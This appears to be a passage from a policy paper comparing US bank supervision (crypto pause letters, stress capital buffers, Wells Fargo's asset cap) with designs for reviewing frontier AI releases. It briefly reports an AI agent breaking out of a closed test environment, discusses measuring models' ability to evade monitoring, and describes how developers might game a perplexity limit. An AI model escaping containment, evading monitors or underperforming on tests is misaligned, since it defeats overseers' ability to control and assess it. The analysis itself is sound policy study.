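Slow supervisors were probably not the only cause. A financial crisis intervened, and by 2014 a bank had to meet the minimum ratios under both methods, so approval could no longer lower its overall requirement and banks had less reason to hurry. Still, the rules set a minimum length for the trial but no firm maximum, and they set no deadline for a supervisor to say whether a bank had passed. In 2026, regulators proposed to stop requiring the largest banks to make the advanced calculation, according to a comment letter from PNC (2026), a large regional bank.

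### Crypto-assets and the missing clock

In 2020 and early 2021, the OCC said in three letters that national banks could keep crypto-assets for customers, hold the reserves behind stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar) and use blockchain networks for payments. In November 2021, under new leadership, it issued Interpretive Letter 1179, which required banks to notify their supervisory office in writing and wait for its written non-objection before starting (OCC, 2021). A bank had to show that it had adequate controls, but the OCC did not promise to answer by any date.

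The FDIC and the Federal Reserve followed with their own procedures, and for a while the three agencies asked banks for slightly different things.

| Document | What the bank had to do | Deadline for the agency | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC Interpretive Letter 1179, November 2021 | Wait for a written non-objection | None | 7 March 2025 |
| FDIC letter FIL-16-2022, April 2022 | Notify the FDIC of current or planned activities | None | 28 March 2025 |
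| Federal Reserve letter SR 22-6, August 2022 | Notify the Federal Reserve before starting | None | 24 April 2025 |
| Federal Reserve letter SR 23-8, August 2023 | Wait for a written non-objection before issuing, holding or dealing in dollar stablecoins | None | 24 April 2025 |

SR 23-8 applied only to state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. The FDIC's procedure became the most contentious of the four, though it looked lighter because the agency asked only for notice and promised feedback "in a timely manner".

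Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC sent letters asking certain banks to pause their crypto-related activities, or not to expand them, and to provide more information. The first of these letters went out before the notice requirement existed. *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), a report by the agency's inspector general, found that the FDIC had not set an expected time for reviewing the information and replying, and had not defined what would count as the end of a review.

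One bank described its plans and asked the FDIC to approve them. The FDIC replied that its procedure "does not provide for the issuance of an FDIC non-objection" but still asked the bank not to proceed until it had received feedback. An FDIC official told the inspector general that "final" feedback meant only the last stage of internal review.

By August 2023 the FDIC had given feedback to some of the banks it had asked to pause. Others had dropped their plans or were no longer under FDIC supervision, and the rest had received no feedback. The published version blacks out the number in each group. Given the dates of the letters, a bank still waiting that August had waited between about three and 17 months.

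The inspector general also found that the FDIC had listed the risks of crypto-assets without estimating how likely or serious they were. This made reviews harder to finish, because examiners had no agreed level of risk to compare a bank's plans with. The FDIC accepted both of the report's recommendations and promised to set expected review times by 30 January 2024.

The FDIC (2025) released 790 pages of correspondence on 5 February 2025, including 64 records about the 24 banks that had received pause letters. Travis Hill, then its acting chairman, said the documents showed repeated requests for information and months of silence, and that most banks had stopped trying. Hill had criticised the policy before taking charge of the agency, but the inspector general, who worked under the previous leadership, had already found the same lack of deadlines.

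The letters also contained useful supervisory guidance. A legal analysis on LexBlog argued that they show how banks should assess the risks of services such as holding and trading digital assets for customers, and urged regulators to share such lessons regularly in anonymous form. If the FDIC had done this in 2022, a bank could have read what examiners had asked others and prepared its answers before submitting a plan.

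All three agencies withdrew their procedures within seven weeks in the spring of 2025. Compliance Cohort's *OCC Reaffirms That Certain Crypto-Asset Activities Are Permissible* explains that the OCC replaced its non-objection process with ordinary supervision, so a national bank could start a permitted activity and examiners would review it later. The OCC has since published a table of every formal request it received under Letter 1179. A bank that had spent money answering examiners' questions had no advantage over one that had waited for the policy to change.

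### Caution or an unannounced ban

The agencies had good reasons to be careful. The FDIC told the inspector general that it had not known which banks were dealing in crypto-assets when interest grew quickly in 2021. The stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022, a month after the FDIC began asking. The crypto lenders Voyager and Celsius went bankrupt that July and the exchange FTX in November, while the price of Bitcoin fell from over $47,000 to less than $17,000 during the year. Some customers could not get their money, and some crypto companies had falsely suggested that the FDIC insured it. The OCC (2021) had said that its procedure would give assurance that banks were conducting these activities responsibly.

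Critics think the agencies wanted to keep crypto-assets out of banking without announcing a ban they would have to defend. In testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2025), Paul Grewal, the chief legal officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, described a "debanking trend" and asked Congress to help reverse it. Coinbase had a stake in the dispute, since it needs banks and had backed a lawsuit to obtain the pause letters. The agencies had repeatedly said they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any type of customer.

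The FDIC knew of 96 banks that were interested or active in crypto-assets in January 2023, and it sent pause letters to 24, which does not look like a complete ban. It reported that most of those 24 had since given up their plans, and suggested that the crypto market's troubles had changed their minds. That is plausible, but banks might also have given up because they had no idea when the pause would end, and we can't tell from the withdrawals alone why they did.

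There is little evidence that officials planned a ban, but plenty that the procedure could have the same effect for a bank that received a letter. Officials who reject a plan have to give reasons, which someone may challenge, but they can also block it without ever deciding by asking for more information every few months. This was possible because officials' silence did not count as permission and nothing forced the review to end.

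### How a bank can challenge its supervisor

When the Federal Reserve rejected a bank's capital plan, the bank could quickly request reconsideration, but the request went back to the Federal Reserve.

Banks can take most other disputes to an internal appeal. A 1994 law requires each federal banking agency to let banks appeal important supervisory findings, such as examination ratings, to an official who does not report to the one who made them. The agency must also protect the bank from retaliation by its examiners. The OCC sends appeals to its ombudsman. The FDIC created a separate appeals office in 2021 and replaced it in 2022 with a committee drawn from its own leadership. Julie Andersen Hill, a law professor, found in 2015 that banks seldom filed appeals and seldom won them.

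Internal appeals are of little use against delay because there may be no finding to appeal. The same 1994 law requires the agencies to act on a completed application within a year. But a procedure that requires only notice involves no application, and an agency that keeps requesting information can maintain that an application is incomplete.

Courts can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. Custodia, a crypto bank in Wyoming, applied in October 2020 for an account at the Federal Reserve, which would have given it direct access to the payment system, and sued over the delay in June 2022. The Federal Reserve rejected the application in January 2023. Custodia lost in a district court in 2024 and again on appeal in October 2025, five years after it applied.

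Custodia was unusual because it had little existing business that a supervisor could make difficult. An ordinary bank that challenges an agency's decision will still need that agency's goodwill for its next merger, examination and new product. Confidentiality rules make it hard for the bank to argue its case in public, and news of a dispute could worry depositors. Judges also tend to defer to supervisors' predictions about risk, and a bank that wins may only get its application sent back to the same agency for another decision.

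Banks therefore prefer to sue through trade associations, as they did in 2024 over the secrecy of the stress test. An association can challenge a general rule without exposing any one bank, but it can do little about a letter addressed to a single bank.

AI developers are in a similar position, although Anthropic has been willing to sue the Pentagon. The company negotiated over the export controls of June 2026 instead and had its models back in 18 days. A court might not have been faster. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual form of judicial review, so a company is left with narrower arguments, such as that an official exceeded the law or violated the Constitution.

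### What a wait costs when models improve quickly

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. The table compares this with the slower trend METR (2026) had found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months.

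| Length of wait | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |

The two shorter waits come from the final and draft versions of the June executive order. The two longer ones are typical waits for European banks seeking to change a model. If a reviewer of AI models took that long, the best new models would have horizons 10 to 32 times as long by the time it decided, and few people would still want the model under review.

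The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A 10 per cent change either way would put growth between about 1.7 and 1.9 times over 90 days, and between about 8 and 13 times over a year. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR also noted in January 2026 that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

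A time horizon that is 1.8 times as long does not make a model 1.8 times as useful or as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks are also mostly software work, so the trend is a poor guide to how much a delay would harm a hospital or a school.

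A fixed wait does not put the public further behind with each new model, provided that developers keep working during the review. Suppose every release waits 90 days and the newest models have horizons of 20 hours. The public would be using models with horizons of about 11 hours. A year later both figures would be ten times as high, and the public would still be three months behind. A review that gets longer with each model, or that has no end date, does much more damage because the public keeps falling further behind.

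Waiting also hurts some developers more than others. If every developer waits, none loses its place to another, but one that waits while its competitors launch may lose customers for good. This could happen to an American developer whose foreign rivals face no review. A wait can still be valuable if people use it, for example if software companies spend ninety days repairing flaws that a new model has found.

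These figures support a short review that has a firm end date and starts before the model is finished, but they do not show that 30 days is enough to test a model properly. Rapid progress also makes a hurried review riskier, because a new model is more likely to have abilities that nobody thought to test for in the last one.

### What should happen if the reviewer misses the deadline

If silence means permission, as it does when someone buys control of an American bank, the reviewer bears the consequences of delay and so has a reason to act on time. But a dangerous model could be released because an examiner was ill or a laboratory was busy. If silence means refusal, a dangerous model can't be released just because the reviewer missed a deadline. But the reviewer can then block a release by doing nothing, and officials may prefer that to making a decision they would have to defend.

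Suppose reviewers miss the deadline for 20 releases, one of which would do serious harm. Treating silence as permission allows the harmful release, while treating it as refusal stops that release but also delays 19 harmless ones. Refusal is the better rule if one harmful release does more damage than 19 needless delays. The case for refusal may be even stronger in practice, because reviewers are more likely to run late on the models that worry them.

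A mistaken release can do more damage if the developer can't undo it, so the default should vary with the kind of release.

| Release | If the deadline passes without a decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access for a few vetted partners | The developer may go ahead | It can cut off a small number of known users |
| Public service on the developer's computers | A named senior official has a few days to decide, after which the developer may go ahead | It can withdraw the service, though some harm may already have occurred |
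| Downloadable weights | The developer may not go ahead, but can ask a court at once to order a decision | Nobody can recall the weights |

For a public service, the extra step keeps an overworked examiner from releasing a model by accident and makes a named person responsible for any further delay. For a release of weights, the developer needs the right to go to court because officials could otherwise postpone the release indefinitely by staying silent. Officials might issue a hasty refusal just before the deadline to protect themselves. A duty to give specific reasons would discourage this, and the developer could at least appeal the refusal.

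### When the clock may stop

A deadline means little if the reviewer controls when it starts. The FDIC's promised reform had this weakness because the agency planned to count its response time from the date it decided it had received enough information. An agency that wanted more time could delay that date by repeatedly finding the submission incomplete.

The EU's rules on buying a large stake in a bank are much tighter. Supervisors have 60 working days to assess the buyer. They can pause this period once to request missing information, usually for no more than 20 working days, and must make the request by the fiftieth working day. They can ask further questions after that, but doing so doesn't pause the period again. If they have not opposed the purchase in writing by the deadline, it counts as approved.

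An AI review could copy these rules with shorter periods. The reviewer would have a few days to confirm that the file was complete or list what was missing, and could then pause a 30-day clock once, for perhaps ten days. The developer would need limits too, or it could hand over thousands of pages on the last day of a pause. If the developer retrained the model during the review, the clock should restart for any tests the change could affect. A developer that answered late would delay its own review rather than reduce the reviewer's time.

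### Emergency orders, reasons and a fast court

Some problems appear only after a release, and officials may have to act within hours. Under banking law, a regulator can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order if a bank's conduct is likely to do serious damage before an ordinary case could finish. The order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The regulator must also bring formal charges, and the bank has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend or limit the order.

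This arrangement suits AI better than the export controls of June 2026, which had no expiry date and offered no comparable access to a judge. An emergency suspension could lapse after two weeks unless the agency replaced it with a reasoned decision. Two weeks should be enough to repeat a reported jailbreak on the suspended model and competing models. If officials could not show by then that the suspended model added a serious danger, it would go back on sale.

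Written reasons matter even when nobody goes to court, because a developer that doesn't know why it failed cannot fix the problem. Ovais Rehman Shah makes a similar case for written records in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. On 7 April 2026, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five banks on Claude Mythos Preview. They published no account of the meeting and left no written record. Shah wants regulators to send attendees a confidential summary after any such meeting, so that boards and courts can later tell what the officials conveyed.

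Shah acknowledges that officials may prefer to write nothing down, because records can surface in lawsuits and limit what they can do next time. But the banks' lawyers will produce their own versions of what officials wanted, and the officials will be unable to correct them. Protecting secrets is a more serious difficulty for a release review, but the reviewer could give the full reasons to the developer alone and publish only which criterion the model failed. Even that would help outsiders notice if officials treated one company more harshly than another. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute fears that government influence over early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

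A court case that took as long as Custodia's would be useless to an AI developer. Congress could instead give a developer ten days to file and a court 30 days to rule, and have the judge review any secret evidence in private. Judges are poorly placed to decide whether a model is safe, but they can check whether the reviewer applied the published criteria, considered the developer's evidence and treated similar models alike. The developer could not publish the weights until the court ruled, but a judge could let an existing service continue for some users or with its riskiest functions switched off.

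## Choosing between a veto, conditions and automatic limits

A judge who lets an AI service keep running with its riskiest functions switched off takes a middle course between permission and refusal. Bank regulators have several such remedies, and the Federal Reserve came to prefer them to vetoing banks' capital plans. It gave up most objections over planning in 2019 and replaced objections over capital with an automatic limit on payouts in 2020.

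### Why most objections over planning ended

The Federal Reserve introduced this objection to make banks fix the poor risk management it saw during the financial crisis. By 2018 it found that most firms met or nearly met its expectations, so it considered that purpose largely achieved. It also explained that supervisors had been moving the same checks into their ordinary examinations, and that a new rating system for large banks would cover capital planning year-round (Federal Register, 2019).

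Several commenters on the proposal agreed, arguing that judging a bank's planning is supervisory work, which belongs in the usual private channels, and that an unexpected public rejection could set off a market reaction that harmed the bank. Two commenters wanted to keep the objection, and one of them argued that it helped protect the quality of the data banks used in their stress tests. The wrong figures that four banks supplied in 2015 gave this argument some support.

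A bank was no longer subject to the Federal Reserve's objection once it had faced the review for four years in a row and passed in the fourth. A bank that failed in the fourth year remained subject to objection until it passed. For all other banks, the power to object lapsed at the end of 2020. Four of the five firms still subject to objection in 2019 were due to reach their fourth year in 2020, according to the Federal Reserve Board (2019). The 2017 exemption had depended on a bank's size rather than its record.

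Supervisors could still give a bank a poor rating, take enforcement action or publicly order it to cut its payouts. But they now had to start a case themselves, whereas under the old rule the bank had to satisfy them before it could make payouts. The ratings are also confidential, so investors no longer learn each year which large banks plan badly.

### How the stress capital buffer works

By 2018 the Federal Reserve was limiting payouts in two ways at once. It could object to a capital plan once a year. Banks also had to hold a fixed buffer of 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets on top of their minimum capital, and a bank that dipped into this buffer automatically faced limits on dividends, buybacks and some bonuses. Tarullo had suggested merging the two systems in 2016. The Federal Reserve Board (2020) did so by replacing the fixed buffer with one based on each bank's own stress test:

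**Stress capital buffer = (CET1 ratio at the start − lowest CET1 ratio under stress) + four quarters of planned dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets**

The calculation uses the dividends planned for the fourth to seventh quarters of the nine-quarter test and the risk-weighted assets projected for the quarter in which the ratio is lowest. If the result is below 2.5 per cent, the buffer is 2.5 per cent.

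Suppose a bank's CET1 ratio falls from 12.0 per cent to 8.9 per cent under stress, a drop of 3.1 points. Its planned dividends of $1 billion equal 0.5 per cent of its $200 billion of risk-weighted assets. Adding the two gives a buffer of 3.6 per cent. With the 4.5 per cent minimum, the bank needs a CET1 ratio above 8.1 per cent to make payouts without restriction. This example leaves out the surcharge that the largest banks must add for their importance to the financial system.

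A bank that started with a ratio of exactly 8.1 per cent would lose 3.1 percentage points in the imagined recession and 0.5 to a year of dividends, leaving it at the 4.5 per cent minimum.

A bank that falls below its requirement faces payout limits that tighten in four steps, each covering a quarter of the buffer. The limits are percentages of "eligible retained income". For a bank that normally pays out most of its profit, this is its average quarterly profit over the past year. The last column assumes an average of $1 billion.

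| CET1 ratio of the example bank | Share of eligible retained income it may pay out | Most it may pay in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8.1 per cent | No automatic limit | No automatic limit |
| Above 7.2, up to 8.1 | 60 per cent | $600 million |
| Above 6.3, up to 7.2 | 40 per cent | $400 million |
| Above 5.4, up to 6.3 | 20 per cent | $200 million |
| 5.4 or below | Nothing without permission | 0 |

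An earlier definition of eligible retained income would have made the first step much harsher. It was the past year's profit minus what the bank had already paid out. A healthy bank that had paid out everything it earned would have had no eligible income, so the 60 per cent limit would have stopped it from paying out anything more. Commenters pointed out that such a bank could lose its whole dividend because a new stress test had raised its buffer slightly. The Federal Reserve changed the definition so that payouts would shrink gradually.

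Once banks have their buffer, they also generally no longer need permission to pay out more than they planned, and only have to report the extra payment within 15 days. A bank needs permission again if its risks change so much that it has to submit a new plan. The Federal Reserve normally announces each buffer by 30 June. The bank then has two business days to adjust its planned payouts and 15 days to ask for reconsideration, and the buffer applies from 1 October.

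### What the automatic rule misses

Some commenters wanted the Federal Reserve to keep assuming that banks would continue all their dividends and buybacks for nine quarters, since many had kept paying well into the last crisis. The new formula counts only four quarters of dividends and no buybacks. If the example bank started with a ratio of 8.1 per cent and paid dividends for all nine quarters, it would pay out about 1.1 points rather than the 0.5 the formula counts, and its ratio would fall to 3.9 per cent, below the minimum. The Federal Reserve relied on the automatic limits to stop a bank from paying dividends for that long.

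Banks thought even four quarters of planned dividends were too many, because the automatic limits would already cut a troubled bank's dividends. The Federal Reserve Board kept the four quarters to encourage banks to plan their dividends ahead. It dropped a proposed buffer for the leverage ratio and said the final rule left CET1 requirements unchanged. Governor Lael Brainard voted against the rule, warning that it would let large banks materially reduce their capital after several years of paying out more than they earned.

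An automatic limit can respond only to what it measures. Ten of the Federal Reserve's 12 published objections concerned planning alone, so a capital formula would have stopped none of those banks. The buffer replaced objections over capital levels, which the Federal Reserve had almost stopped making. Objections over planning gave way to ordinary examinations, which are much harder for outsiders to follow.

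Officials still exercise judgement under the formula. They no longer decide whether to block a bank that falls short, as they did with State Street and Zions, but they choose the scenario and build the models that set the buffer. They can also impose restrictions outside the formula. In June 2020, during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve stopped buybacks and limited dividends at all the large banks. Similar restrictions lasted until mid-2021, even though the new buffers had taken effect in October 2020.

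### Averaging two years of results

A requirement tied to a yearly test changes with each year's results. Goldman Sachs's buffer fell from 6.2 to 3.4 per cent in 2025, a larger change than most banks' entire buffer under the old fixed rule. Such swings make it hard for a bank to plan, and some of them come from a new scenario or model rather than a change in the bank.

In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to average the falls in the CET1 ratio from the two latest stress tests and to apply new buffers from 1 January instead of 1 October. If the example bank's fall rose from 3.1 percentage points one year to 5.1 the next, the average would be 4.1, and adding dividends of 0.5 would give a buffer of 4.6 per cent rather than 5.6. The proposal was still pending in February 2026, when the Federal Reserve froze existing buffers until 2027.

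Averaging is reasonable if most of the year-to-year change is noise, but if the bank has become riskier, the average leaves out half of the increase for a year. Averaging would work poorly for AI because each new model is usually more capable than the last, so an average over two generations would nearly always understate the danger of the newer one. Testing the same model repeatedly is a better way to reduce noise.

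### Conditions, and the limit on Wells Fargo's growth

The conditional non-objections described earlier let a bank pay out while it repaired a specific fault by a deadline. A bank that missed the deadline could expect an objection, so it had reason to finish the repair on time. Such a condition works when the regulator can name the fault, the bank can repair it within months, and little harm is likely in the meantime.

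Wells Fargo's problems were wider. Its employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, and the Federal Reserve concluded that the bank had put growth ahead of managing its risks. In February 2018 the Fed ordered the bank not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its board's oversight and risk management. The bank could keep serving its customers, and it could expand any business it chose as long as it shrank something else.

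The cap cost Wells Fargo little at first and more every year. JPMorgan Chase had grown by about 70 per cent by the time the Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025. This rising cost is an advantage over a blocked dividend, which a foreign parent with other income may hardly notice. Even so, Wells Fargo took more than seven years to satisfy its supervisor. The cap also restrained lending and deposit-taking unrelated to the false accounts, and in April 2020 the Federal Reserve had to relax it so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses.

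The limit applied automatically, since anyone could compare the bank's assets with $1.95 trillion, but its removal was not automatic. Officials had to judge, after outside reviews of the bank's work, whether it had done enough. A growth limit on an AI developer would need a written list of repairs and a date for judging them, or it could become the kind of endless pause that the FDIC imposed on crypto-assets.

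### The same remedies for AI releases

Each remedy has a counterpart for AI, and they suit different dangers.

| Remedy for AI | Closest banking precedent | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Objection to a capital plan | Harm that nobody could undo, such as publishing dangerous weights | Doubt alone can hold back a useful model |
| Release to selected partners | The ECB's limit on what a bank may gain from a model before inspection | A model that defenders need before attackers have it | Partners gain an advantage over everyone else |
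| Repair by a deadline | Conditional non-objection | A named fault that can do little harm meanwhile | The reviewer must be willing to act when the date passes |
| Growth limit | Wells Fargo's asset cap | Poor security or management across the whole company | It can last for years |
| Safeguards required at each capability level | A buffer that rises with projected losses | Dangers that tests can measure | Nobody knows exactly how much protection each level needs |
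| Automatic restriction | The four steps of payout limits | Safeguards that can weaken after release | It misses whatever the measure leaves out |

Selected release gives a model only to chosen partners, which limits how many people can misuse it and produces evidence about how it behaves in use. The previews of Mythos and GPT-5.6 worked this way. Selected release needs an end date and published criteria for choosing partners, because a government that controls the list can reward its friends. It also can't contain a model once a partner leaks its weights or a thief steals them.

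A growth limit could hold a developer to its current number of users, or to models no more capable than those it already sells, until it fixes its security. The limit on capability would hurt within months, because capabilities double several times a year on METR's measure. It would put much more pressure on a developer than the asset cap put on Wells Fargo, so a reviewer should reserve it for serious failures.

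Requiring safeguards by capability level is most like the way the stress capital buffer sets a requirement. A bank that would lose more under stress must hold more capital, and a developer whose model could do more damage would need stronger protection. Many developers' own policies already take this form. The buffer's payout steps could be a model for what happens if the protection later fails. Suppose testers attack a live model every week. If its safeguards stopped fewer than 99 per cent of attacks, new accounts could lose access to the hacking functions. Below 97 per cent, every account outside a vetted group could lose access, and below 95 per cent the developer would switch the functions off. These percentages are invented, but if a developer agreed to real ones beforehand, it would know what to expect, and officials would not have to improvise an order at short notice.

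### Whether AI has a number like the capital ratio

A single number would make automatic limits much simpler. The one with the most support from a developer is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that really came next, and average the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

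**Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N**

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/8 in another. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call this average "pretraining loss" because they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

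In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated degree. The essay also revealed OpenAI's own scores, which competitors could use to judge its progress.

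Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The rules for the Federal Reserve's buffer specify all three.

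One reason for wanting a shared limit is much like the case for an outside decision on dividends in 2008. An AI agent broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI, and in September the company paused training and testing of its strongest models. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it lost ground to its competitors as a result of the pause.

Perplexity is useful because it changes smoothly and has kept tracking progress after models outgrew many benchmarks. A developer also knows it before the later stages of training, long before a release. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

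The most serious problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. According to Kaplan's figures, as given in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

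OpenAI's release history supports the same conclusion. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just past GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have let through most of what OpenAI released until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so such a limit would catch more releases now.

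Kaplan also expects developers to manipulate the number. A bank wants its losses to look small, while a developer near the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, though it may be as capable as any other model. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would find it harder to judge whether a developer had changed its training method for honest reasons. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden ability.

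Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 300, but one divides the page into 300 tokens and the other into 250. Their average losses per token are 1.0 and 1.2. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the difference. Scores also depend on the text used. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Larsen and colleagues believe a third party could fairly easily put together a shared set of texts.

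Kaplan's third worry is that developers under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also spend the time finding better training methods. If the limit was later lifted, they could use all of these methods at once. Larsen and colleagues share this concern and would also limit research into better pretraining methods, but they still favour a perplexity limit because a weak shared standard could be improved later.

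The laws of California, New York and the EU rely on an older alternative, the amount of computing power used in training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws assume progress comes from ever larger pretraining, just as developers were turning to other methods. The warning now looks justified. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. California adds later training to the total, so some may still cross its threshold of 10²⁶, but the margin is uncomfortably thin. Perplexity has the advantage that it falls when a developer learns to get more from the same computing power.

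Neither number fully replaces a capital ratio, which compares a bank's protection with its risks. A bank below its requirement can raise more capital and become safer. Perplexity measures only ability, so a developer at the limit cannot improve its score by adding safeguards. Someone has to decide separately when monitoring has become good enough to raise the limit. That decision looks much more like the old review of planning than like the buffer.

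Kaplan would track several things besides loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well people oversee the actions of AI agents inside the company. This last measure is the most like a bank's capital, because a developer can raise it by adding protection. But a company could review 99 per cent of its agents' actions and still miss the harmful ones, so an examiner would need to check even a high figure.

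Automatic limits can use several measures. Banks had to meet a minimum for every capital ratio, and a developer could likewise have to stop if it crossed any one of several limits. A limit on overall capability would have caught o3 even though its loss looked ordinary. Because each measure can easily be misleading, crossing a limit should at first trigger a review and hold the model at its current level of access until the review ends. Perplexity is well suited to triggering a review, since it would alert reviewers while the developer was still training the model.

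## Whether advance sign-off prevented bank failures

Vetoes, conditions and automatic limits are all based on the belief that an outside check makes a bank less likely to fail. There is fairly good evidence that closer supervision lowers risk, but nobody has shown that the yearly decision on capital plans did so by itself. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, needed a rescue three months after it passed a stress test. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after its supervisors found many of its faults.

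### Capital after 2009 and the shock of 2020

The largest US banks more than doubled the ratio of their common equity to risk-weighted assets between early 2009 and the end of 2014. The capital plan reviews explain only part of this rise. By the Federal Reserve's figures, the ratio had already passed 10 per cent at the end of 2011, before the Federal Reserve had published the results of any review. The emergency test of 2009 had forced ten banks to fill capital gaps, new international rules were raising the minimum, and investors wanted safer banks after 2008. European banks also raised their ratios in those years, without facing a yearly public veto.

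The veto's clearest effect was to keep money in the banks that cut their planned payouts after the private preview. We can't tell whether any of those banks would have failed without the veto.

US unemployment reached almost 15 per cent in April 2020, while the worst scenario in the Federal Reserve's stress test that year had it peaking at 10 per cent. No large US bank failed, and the large banks as a group ended the year with higher capital ratios than they started with. But Congress committed trillions of dollars in aid, which helped households and businesses keep paying their loans. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates almost to zero, lent widely and restricted banks' payouts to shareholders. The banks would probably have lost far more without this help, so 2020 is a poor test of whether their capital was enough.

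### Studies of what closer supervision does

Supervisors spend the most time on banks that worry them, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others could make supervision look harmful. *The impact of supervision on bank performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses records of how supervisors spent their time to avoid this problem.

The Federal Reserve System has 12 districts, and supervisors watch the largest banks in each more closely than the banks' size, complexity and risk would explain. A bank with $20 billion in assets might be among the largest in one district but not in another. The study could therefore match similar banks that differed in their local rank, and so in how closely supervisors watched them.

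The banks that received more attention from supervisors held safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. According to the researchers' summary on Liberty Street Economics, their shares were also less risky but returned correspondingly less, so shareholders may have given something up.

All three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which supervises banks itself, but other studies reach similar conclusions. *Bank Supervision*, a literature review by Hirtle and Kovner, found that closer supervision reduces risk-taking, with less agreement about its costs. The 2016 study measured the effect of examiners' year-round attention rather than the effect of a veto, so it supports putting skilled examiners inside AI developers more strongly than it supports making releases wait for a decision.

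Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending*, found that the banks most affected by stress tests moved small business lending from riskier markets to safer ones. These banks mainly charged more where they had branches and mainly lent less in risky markets where they had none. Total lending to small businesses did not fall, and small banks seem to have gained share in places that had relied on the tested banks.

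Some of the risk therefore appears to have moved to lenders outside the tests. This may still be an improvement, because a small bank's failure does less damage and local lenders may know their borrowers better. But a regulator that looked only at the tested banks would overstate how much risk had left the banking system.

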